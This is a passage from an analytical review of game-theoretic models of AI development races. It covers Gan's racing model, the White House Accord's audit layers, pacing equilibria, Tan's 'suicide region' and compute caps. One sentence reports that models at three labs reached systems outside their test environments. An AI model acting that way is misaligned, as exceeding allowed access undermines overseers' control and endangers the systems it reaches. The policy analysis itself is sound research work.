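Here $H_{\text{ind}}$ is the average of the labs' cumulative hazards, so each of three labs contributes a third of the danger. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the payoff of every lab. A lab that survives has a business worth $B$ and also receives the prize $\Pi$ if it wins commercial leadership. It discounts the future at rate $r$, which is 0.25 percent a month. Its chance of winning comes from Hirshleifer's difference form, with arrival dates in place of efforts:

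$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ measures how much the market rewards an early arrival. At the baseline value of 0.075 per month, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

Suppose the labs are level and one of them alone takes one more month. Its own system becomes safer, but that system carries only a third of the industry's hazard. The lab's expected payoff therefore rises by $V/N$, or about 2.8 percent, where $N$ is the number of labs. The wait costs it $r$, 0.25 percent. It also loses some chance of the prize, which lowers its payoff by $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, or 2.5 percent, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. It is half in the baseline. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, and multiplying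 both by $N$ gives the racing condition

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Under a common rule on research shares, all the labs take the extra month together. All of the reduction in hazard now counts and nobody's odds change, so delay is worthwhile until

$$V = r.$$

Gan calls the right-hand sides hurdles, because $V$ must reach them before anyone accepts another month. The racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the common rule's 0.25 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3 points. The hazard externality adds 0.5, because each lab ignores the two thirds of the benefit that go to its rivals. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5.

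A higher hurdle means faster research only if $V$ rises with the research share, which it does in the baseline but not for all parameter values.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table shows what the labs do in each case and how dangerous the result is.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
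| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs, $\kappa$ halved | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three racing labs, $\kappa$ doubled | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, so by the end even a research share of 0.06 percent is more compute than the lab owned in total at the start (this reference's own arithmetic). Under the model's common rule, the labs mostly wait while chips and safety knowledge accumulate. A government that could delay the finish by only a year would still cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

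The common rule here maximises the labs' own joint payoff. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the pace it sets may not be the best one for society.

More labs make the race faster and more dangerous, as in the Chicago model, although here each new lab brings its own compute. In the baseline, the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. Gan also tried a version in which each new lab adds its own full hazard. Each lab may then do less research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rose with each added lab in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

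### The contest and the hazard externality

If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent, so the hazard externality looks unimportant.

The contest accounts for less of the gap if the hazard externality is removed first. If each lab had to count all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, its hurdle would be 2.75 percent a month, it would spend 3.1 percent of its compute on research, and the risk would be 33 percent. Removing the contest as well would close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share, averaged over the two orders, is 65 percent.

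The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. A lab gains 2.75 percent from each month it saves, and this gain weighs three times as much in its decision because it counts only a third of the hazard. Either force alone leads to very little research, and both are needed to reach 50 percent.

The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI this century. The racing hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it before the hazard externality and 20 percent if he removes it after. The average is 44 percent, so the externality matters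 slightly more than the contest at this lower level of danger.

### When one lab slows down alone

Gan then holds one lab at a lower research share and lets its two rivals choose their best response. The last column compares the resulting drop in risk with the drop when all three labs adopt that lower share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk, one lab restrained | Risk, common rule at that share | Part of the common rule's gain |
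|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the coordinated share) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the gain in the top row comes from the restrained lab's own system. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent, and their response removes only another four points. Cutting research from 50 to 35 percent delays the rivals by just two months. (These figures are this reference's own calculations from Gan's formulas.)

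When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But its chance of winning may also respond more strongly to extra speed. If one lab cuts its research slightly, rivals slow down if $\Pi/B$ is greater than $N(N-2)$ and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline value of $\Pi/B$, so rivals do not react to a very small cut. With four labs the threshold would be 8.

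In this model, restraint also lowers the expected payoff of a lab that adopts it alone. By this reference's own calculation, a lone lab that adopts the coordinated share has only about a 1 percent chance of the prize, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe becomes less likely. Each rival's payoff more than doubles. If a common rule held all three labs to that share, each lab's payoff would more than triple. Moderate restraint lowers a lone lab's payoff much less than this near-complete restraint does. A lab that cuts its research only to 5 percent loses just a few percent of its payoff and still lowers the risk by ten points.

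A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last either. At the coordinated share, one more month is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the racing hurdle, so each lab would gain by breaking the pledge.

The model probably overstates how much the lone lab's restraint achieves. Its rivals finish their takeoffs after 20 months, while the restrained lab continues until month 69, but the model treats the lab's extra safety as still determining a third of the danger. By then, the rivals would have had AI systems better than any human scientist for four years, and the model assumes that these systems pose no further danger once they exist.

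### When every lab must do more safety work

A government might require a larger safety share and leave speed alone. Gan imposes three different shares on all the labs:

| | 5% for safety | 10% for safety | 25% for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, racing | 75.0% | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Risk, prize unrelated to speed | 11.8% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| Risk, common rule | 5.8% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Research share, racing | 50.0% | 58.9% | 75.0% (the maximum) |
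| Research share, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 0.81% | 2.71% |
| Contest's part of the gap | 91% | 92% | 92% |

Five times as much compute for safety lowers the risk of the race by about 21 percentage points. If the labs kept their research at 50 percent, the risk would fall further, to about 46 percent by this reference's own calculation, so the labs' extra speed cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

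The compute for this extra speed comes from customers. When the safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, customers' share of a lab's compute falls from 45 percent to zero. The lab moves 20 of those points to safety, as the rule requires, and the other 25 to capability research. The labs speed up because more safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, which lowers the value of waiting.

It is doubtful how much of this would happen in reality. The model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so a lab loses nothing by turning customers away. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips and would be much slower to give it up. Anthropic's customers also account for at most 27 percent of its compute spending, so it would have less customer compute to move than the model assumes. Once customer compute runs out, any further safety requirement takes compute from capability research,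 and the labs can no longer speed up in response.

Better safety research has a similar effect. If a month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would raise their research share to 61 percent, leaving the risk at 66 percent. In the cases with better safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

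### If labs published everything

In the model, either of two things slows the race to the coordinated pace: a common rule, or an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once.

All the labs then work from one shared frontier, and it advances with their average research effort, $z$. No lab can get ahead of the others, so speed doesn't help anyone win the prize. When one of $N$ labs does more research, it moves the whole frontier by $1/N$ as much as if all of them had done so. The time saved and the hazard added both shrink by this factor, which cancels out. Each lab therefore weighs the full hazard of faster progress against its own discounting, and research stops at

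$$V(z) = r,$$

the same condition as under a common rule. Separate labs that merely ignored the prize would spend 0.33 percent of their compute on research, but labs with a shared frontier would spend an average of 0.06 percent.

This result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. If a lab delays publishing a finding, it has a head start until it publishes. If it keeps some research private, it again has a reason to hurry. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without publishing their own. He also points out that disclosing how much compute goes to safety would not have the same effect, because it doesn't make any findings public.

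Gan treats the danger as misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, so the model doesn't count the harm from people who would use published advances to misuse AI. Each lab would also have an incentive to withhold findings, because if the others publish everything, a lab that holds back one important finding gains the kind of lead that openness is supposed to prevent.

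### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Gan applies his model to it. The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models for four "layers of controls and audits". According to the passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will

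- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that problems get fixed;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The clause about hacking responds to recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All three had reported cases in which their models reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

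None of the layers limits how fast a company develops its models or how it divides its compute. The accord sets no penalties. It does not call for immediate legislation either, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories write only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so the signatories choose their own auditors, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

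Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Each lab still chooses its own research share, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month. The audits could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more or better safety work, but the labs would then speed up and lose part of the benefit. Even a 25 percent safety share at every lab would leave the risk at 53.6 percent, and the accord doesn't require any safety share. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

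Gan reads the accord correctly, but his conclusion follows almost directly from his model's assumption that audits can affect only how much a lab knows about safety. In practice, an auditor who found a serious problem might hold up a training run or a release, because the accord commits companies to fixing the problems they find. If auditors did this to all the labs, the accord would slow the race a little, even though it doesn't mention speed. Whether they would depends on how independent and strict they are, which the model does not describe.

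The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Such meetings could help them agree on a common rule on pace, but Crowell & Moring say the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among AI companies to "pace" development. Gan argues that competition law should distinguish rules on pace and safety from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that exempting such rules would be harmless.

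### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes his main inputs from a worked example in a policy proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The example has three companies, a takeoff of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, all of which are judgments. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan instead uses this 40 percent as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and derives from it how quickly safety research works. Nearly everything in the model depends on that rate. If the pause left a risk above about 49 percent, no value of $\kappa$ would lead labs to spend half their compute on research.

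The model also does not explain why labs race at 50 percent. Gan assumes that they do and chooses $\kappa$ to match. Since discounting and the hazard externality together justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent a month, the contest has to account for the rest. Its 94 percent share of the difference between the two hurdles is therefore largely a product of the calibration. Nobody has measured $\kappa$, and halving it cuts the risk of the race from 75 to 49 percent.

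The calibration fails for short or fairly safe takeoffs. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.075, labs in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put all the compute they can into research. The calibration also fails when the catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because labs would then put more than 50 percent of their compute into research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that a forecast for an all-out race should be higher than these general estimates. That is reasonable, but many researchers would probably still put the risk in a range where the contest explains little or nothing.

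The model's most important omission for a study of safety investment is that labs do not choose how much to invest in safety. Gan had to fix the safety share because customers have no value in the model, so a lab free to choose would move all of the customers' compute to safety. The paper therefore explains why labs go too fast but not why they would neglect safety research. Labs also choose their speed only once and cannot react if a rival pulls ahead or breaks a promise.

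The results also depend on two assumptions about compute. The first is that it doubles every six months. Without that growth, a lab that used 0.06 percent of its compute for research would need more than 70 years to finish instead of 69 months, by this reference's calculation. The second is that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so the growth doesn't speed it up. Racing looked less dangerous when Gan dropped this assumption in his paper on safety research.

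The paper is new, and its only author, Gan, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. He says he checked all the output. Recalculating from the published formulas for this reference gave the same takeoff lengths and 53.6 percent risk, so the inputs are more open to doubt than the arithmetic. Gan varied many of those inputs one at a time, and removing the contest first always closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap, but he reports the effect of a lone lab's restraint only for the baseline. The 27 percent figure also depends on the assumption that there are three labs, each carrying a third of the danger. A lab could achieve more by slowing down alone if its systems were much more dangerous than its rivals', and less if it were far behind them.

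## When rivals pause and when they rush: two models of timing

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed only once. Two other models let players react over time, and they give different results on voluntary restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment, and they sometimes keep to a safe pace without a contract or a regulator. In Tan's *The Suicide Region* (December 2025), two states decide when to deploy AGI, and both rush even when they expect to lose by doing so. Tan has since revised the paper and retitled it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

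### Two firms and a moving safety line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability $A_i$ is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold $X$, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate $g < 1$ that the firms can't influence.

The hazard is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold, and then tends to grow with the distance $D$ between them. Because the hazard comes from existing capabilities, it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

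Until a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, firm $i$ earns

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

per unit of time, where $A_j$ is its rival's capability and $\alpha > \beta > 0$. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at rate $r$.

The paper focuses on Markov perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold, so firms don't punish each other for past behavior. In any situation the game might reach, no firm could do better by changing its own plan.

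In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races, while the leader chooses when to pause or slow down so that it can catch up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the safety threshold and move at speed $g$ if they are on it. If they are moderately above it, they pause until the threshold reaches them. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long and expose them to too much danger.

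### When pacing holds

The conditions are simplest if the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ everywhere above the threshold. Consider two level firms on the threshold. Slowing from full speed to $g$ together costs each of them the growth from its own progress but spares it the damage from its rival's, so profits grow more slowly by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. In return, both avoid the hazard. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if

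$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. Its profits grow more slowly by $(1-g)\alpha$, so racing remains its best reply as long as

$$\lambda \leq (1-g)\alpha.$$

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not, because a leader at the safety threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. When the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which a race from the safety threshold would be worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

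In the middle range, danger alone doesn't decide what happens. Both firms prefer pacing, but each needs the other to respond.

The paper's worked example has $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$. The hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety and the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both have a capability of 0.30.

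The leader should slow down if its rival will stay at the pace of safety after catching up, but not if the rival will race on. If both firms stay at that pace after the slowdown, the leader's expected discounted profits are 0.370 times its initial rate of profit (this reference's own calculation from the paper's formulas). If the rival races on and the leader has to join it, they are only 0.340 times that rate, compared with 0.345 if the leader races from the start. Slowing down therefore gains the leader 0.025 if it succeeds and loses only 0.005 if the leader has misjudged its rival.

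The firms also accept long pauses in this example. Suppose they are level and 0.3 above the threshold. Safety takes 0.6 units of time to reach them, and the chance of a disaster in the meantime is 44 percent. They still prefer to wait, and would wait even at about 0.65 above the threshold (both figures are again this reference's own). None of these numbers describes a real industry, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

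If firms can base their speed on the whole history of play, they can also both pace under the threat that if either ever stops pacing, both will race forever. If the hazard is low enough for the threat to be credible, it supports permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. But firms that can cooperate don't always choose safety, because for some values in the middle range, both earn more by taking turns racing while the other waits than they would by pacing. Taking turns carries a risk that pacing avoids.

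### Why a lower speed limit may leave the race in place

Faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing can still be an equilibrium when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard rises from zero at the threshold in proportion to distance. When safety is faster, a race pulls ahead of it more slowly and becomes less dangerous. But a firm also gains less by racing instead of pacing, so the danger and the gain shrink together. With the other values of the worked case, racing is an equilibrium for hazard slopes up to about 7.5 when safety moves at half the firms' top speed, and up to 4 when it moves at almost their top speed (this reference's own calculation).

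A hard compute cap changes the other side of this comparison by lowering the firms' top speed. The paper doesn't model a cap, but its equations can represent one after a change of units. The table shows which profiles are equilibria in the worked case and in a case where the hazard rises less steeply. All entries are this reference's own calculations.

| Top speed | Speed of safety | Hazard slope of 6.4 | Hazard slope of 4 |
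|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Racing and pacing | Racing and pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Pacing only | Racing and pacing |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.5 | Pacing only | Racing and pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Racing and pacing | Racing and pacing |

With the steeper slope, a cap that lowers the top speed by 30 percent removes the racing equilibrium. With the gentler slope, no cap removes it as long as the firms can still outpace safety. In the last row, the cap also halves the speed of safety research, and racing survives in both cases. So a cap might end the race, but only if the danger rises steeply enough and safety research can keep its pace with less compute.

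Whether racing is an equilibrium depends heavily on the shape of the hazard near the threshold, and nobody knows which shape is right for AI. If crossing the threshold brings an immediate hazard $\lambda_0$ instead of a gradual one, racing stops being an equilibrium once $(1-g)\alpha$ falls below $\lambda_0$. With $\alpha = 2$ and an immediate hazard of 0.2, that happens when safe development proceeds at more than 90 percent of top speed.

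### What rivals can't see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but companies use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag $L$ between building a capability and deploying it, and assumes that only deployed capabilities earn profits, cause danger or become visible. A firm that stops cooperating can then race unseen for the whole lag and build a lead of $L(1-g)$, which its rival can never close if both race afterwards.

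Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is low and works at any lag when the hazard is high enough. In between, it holds only up to a maximum lag. With the worked case's values, that maximum is 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, which is closer to the lower cutoff (this reference's own arithmetic). Pacing is therefore most fragile where firms only slightly prefer it to racing.

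Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the company. This gives outside audits a use that Gan's model leaves out, but only if the rival learns what the auditor finds. An auditor who reported only to the board committee that the White House Accord requires would not change the lag.

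Slow news about a rival is even more harmful if a firm that stops can't start again. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good. Only development creates danger in this model, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from further progress, with the rival stopped, equals the hazard. For example, if another month of work would raise profits by 2 percent, they stop by the time that month carries a 2 percent risk. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will see it stop and, as the only one still developing, will want to stop too.

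With slow detection, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. With fast detection, all equilibria end in a stop, but each firm would like the other to go first. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm may face a rival that never stops. If the firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then eliminate the equilibrium in which firms stop at once, because a firm risks less by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast detection restores it.

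A threat to resume racing must also be credible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between governments in which a race from the start would carry an 80 percent risk. At that risk, the leading government would rather keep waiting than resume racing if its rival broke the pause, so the threat does not deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's game with reversible speeds, extreme danger does not create this problem, because a firm that breaks away is worse off even if its rival does not respond.

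### When a shared disaster drops out

Tan starts from real options theory, which treats a possible investment as an option that its owner can use now or keep for later. Uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable. But a rival may act first, and Tan asks how far the fear of this can override the value of waiting.

Two states can deploy AGI. It is worth $V$ if it works, and deploying it costs $I$. The probability $\pi$ that it is safe grows with the time $\tau$ spent on research, according to $\pi = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is now the speed of safety learning. If it is unsafe, each state loses $D$, which here means the cost of the disaster. The state that deploys second receives a share $S$ of the value. The leader and the follower therefore expect

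$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{Follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once $V$ exceeds

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi},$$

whatever the size of $D$. For the deployment to be worth more than nothing to the leader, however, $V$ has to exceed

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

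Between these two values lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state deploys first although it expects to lose by doing so.

If $\pi$ is 80 percent, $I$ is 10, $D$ is 100 and the winner takes everything, then $V_P$ is 12.5 and $V_S$ is 37.5. (The numbers here and below are this reference's own illustration.) If AGI is worth 30, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20, so each would rather lead. Doubling $D$ to 200 raises $V_S$ to 62.5 but leaves $V_P$ at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without making anyone more careful.

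Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. Refraining from deploying AGI doesn't protect a state in this way. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the argument to Washington and Beijing. According to the article, both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

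The argument is stronger if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The disaster then no longer cancels out, because each state believes it is less likely if that state leads. In the example, a state that puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. A larger $D$ speeds up the race between such states.

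Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or sharing. This is slightly overstated, because a warning shot might also persuade states that AGI is less likely to be safe, and a lower $\pi$ raises $V_P$. If $\pi$ fell from 80 to 50 percent, $V_P$ would rise from 12.5 to 20.

The argument has a larger gap, which is that it compares leading only with following. If AGI is worth 30 and neither state deploys, both get nothing for the moment, which is better than the −6 from leading. Rushing is a best reply only for a state that expects its rival to deploy soon. Tan could answer that this expectation is reasonable, because deployment will be profitable at some later date and each state will want to move just before the other, which can bring the rush forward to $V_P$. But this answer requires both states to be confident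 that someone will eventually deploy. If they thought a lasting pause was possible, waiting could be an equilibrium too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes the option to pause and maximise safety, and finds that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium.

### Making the leader pay, or share

Since the trouble comes from a cost that falls equally on both, Tan suggests adding one that only the leader pays. With a private liability $D_{\text{private}}$ and no share for the follower, the point at which a state wants to lead becomes

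$$V_P = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D_{\text{private}}}{\pi}.$$

A planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only if $V$ exceeded $(I + 2(1-\pi)D)/\pi$, which is 62.5 in the example. A liability of $2D$, or 200, would raise $V_P$ to that threshold. A liability of 100 would raise $V_P$ to 37.5, the value at which the leader breaks even on deployment before paying any liability.

Nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe, so the leader would have to deposit it beforehand, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. Tan admits that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and sees the rule mainly as a guide for severe but survivable disasters. Smaller deposits would still help somewhat.

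The formula also assumes that the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal it forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if the system turns out to be safe. A certain loss deters more than a possible one, so a much smaller deposit would be enough. In the example, it would be 40 instead of 200, by this reference's calculation. The scheme would then depend mostly on the certificate, but the model doesn't include a certifier.

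Sharing the prize works on the other side of the comparison. The necessary share for the follower is

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D},$$

or 40 percent in the example, and it approaches one half as the disaster grows. At exactly one half, neither state ever wants to lead, because the leader pays $I$ and gains nothing extra. That would also block a deployment that was clearly worthwhile. Tan regards such excess caution as a useful margin for error, since a delay costs less than ruin. Bova and colleagues' windfall clause had a similar effect on the 2013 race, but there the money went to good causes, while here it goes to the rival. As with that clause, a military advantage would be hard to share.

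### Why the two models disagree

Both models make the disaster common to all players, so shared danger alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The models differ on whether restraint can reduce the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the more capable firm sets the hazard, and it lowers the risk for everybody when it slows down. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys if the state doesn't, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back only gives away the prize. The weaker firm in Fudenberg and Koh's game is in much the same position as Tan's states, because its pause wouldn't lower the hazard while the leader stayed ahead. Even under the pacing profile, it races until it has caught up.

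It also matters whether falling behind can be reversed. A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow, losing only a little progress, but a state that lets its rival deploy first loses the prize permanently. Because there is no later round, the state can't deter its rival by threatening to punish it afterward.

Observing a rival therefore has different effects in the two models. If firms can still respond, seeing each other clearly helps them keep a common pace. In Tan's account, monitoring calms the race only while it shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end, a state that sees its rival about to succeed may launch an unfinished system to avoid losing.

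Commercial competition over successive models looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's game, since companies can delay a release or resume training, and no single product has ended the contest so far. A race between governments that expect the first AGI to bring lasting dominance is closer to Tan's game. A race could also change from the first kind into the second as AGI approaches, and rivals who expect that change have less reason to pace themselves beforehand.

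A compute cap would affect Tan's race mainly by delaying it. If safety learning has a rate of 0.4 a year, the chance of a safe system is 80 percent after four years and 91 percent after six, so a two-year delay helps even if both states still rush at the end. But if the cap also slows safety learning by a third, the chance after six years is only 80 percent (this reference's own arithmetic).

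## Whether a hard compute cap makes one developer's safety work costlier

A hard compute cap affects how long a race lasts. It also affects what a developer gives up to do safety work, because any extra compute for safety has to come from another use. If only one developer makes this shift, how much it hurts that developer depends on the kind of cap and on how compute affects the chance of winning.

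### What a unit of safety costs

Two developers compete for a prize worth 400. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to its capability compute (the ratio form with $m = 1$), and compute costs 1 per unit. This example and its variations below are this reference's own, and they leave out the benefits of safety in order to isolate its cost. If compute is for sale in any quantity, a developer keeps buying until another unit adds no more to its expected prize than it costs:

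$$400\,\frac{C_2}{(C_1 + C_2)^2} = 1.$$

This gives each of two identical developers 100 units. If one of them also wants 20 units for safety, it pays 20 more for them and keeps its 50 percent chance of winning.

If neither developer can have more than 100 units, the 20 units for safety have to come out of capability research. The developer then has 80 units against its rival's 100, so its chance of winning falls to 44.4 percent and its expected prize falls by 22. That loss is slightly more than the 20 it would pay for those units on the market, because 100 units is what it would have bought for capability anyway. A cap of 50 makes the safety work much more costly. The developer would now pay 2 for another unit if it could get one, so the shadow price is twice the market price. Moving 20 of its 50 units to safety lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 37.5 percent and its expected prize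 by 50.

Long contracts also make the market price of compute a poor guide to the cost of safety. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic expected to spend at least \$518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and that about 80 percent of this was non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity. Anthropic pays for that capacity either way, so the cost of using some of it for safety is only the value of what it would have produced in another use.

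That other use can be very valuable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent \$2.4 billion on serving customers and earned \$16.3 billion in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. Each dollar of compute that served customers brought in almost \$7 on average. Yet Anthropic left demand unmet and kept most of its compute for other work. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue that unit would earn from customers. If so, Anthropic's shadow price of compute is well above what it pays for chips. The \$7 average somewhat overstates the gap, since the next customer may pay less than existing ones and Anthropic also has to pay sales partners.

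### The same share or the same amount

A tighter compute cap does not always lower the chance of winning for a developer that moves compute to safety while its rival keeps everything in capability research. The table shows that developer's chance of winning. The difference-form results use $k = 0.02$.

| | Cap of 100 units each | Cap of 50 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, 20 percent moved | 44.4% | 44.4% |
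| Ratio form, 20 units moved | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| Difference form, 20 percent moved | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| Difference form, 20 units moved | 40.1% | 40.1% |

In the ratio form, a tighter cap makes safety work a greater competitive disadvantage only if that work requires a fixed amount of compute. If it requires a fixed share, the developer falls behind by the same proportion as before. In the difference form, a tighter cap reduces the disadvantage of giving up a fixed share, because 20 percent of a smaller budget is less compute. If safety work requires a fixed amount, such as 20 units, the disadvantage is the same under either cap.

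Some safety work probably takes less compute when a lab's models are smaller, and some probably takes about the same amount regardless. A lab has to test each new model, and those tests should need less compute if a cap keeps its models smaller. Research on a general problem, such as how to detect deception, may need about the same experiments however many chips the lab has.

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the share of its budget that a developer must spend to keep the same odds of safety under a cap depends on the same returns-to-scale condition that determines whether more expensive compute makes a race safer. Suppose a developer with 100 units spends 20 on safety, and a cap then halves its budget and its rival's. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and a safety tax $\theta$ of 0.5, it must spend 27 percent of the smaller budget on safety to keep the same odds. With $\theta = 1.5$, it needs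 only 15 percent, because its less capable system is much easier to make safe. By this reference's own calculation, its chance of winning against a rival that does no safety work goes from 47.2 percent to 46.1 percent when $\theta = 0.5$, and to 47.9 percent when $\theta = 1.5$. A tighter cap therefore slightly reduces the competitive disadvantage of doing safety work alone when the safety tax is high, and slightly increases it when the tax is low.

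### When developers can trade compute

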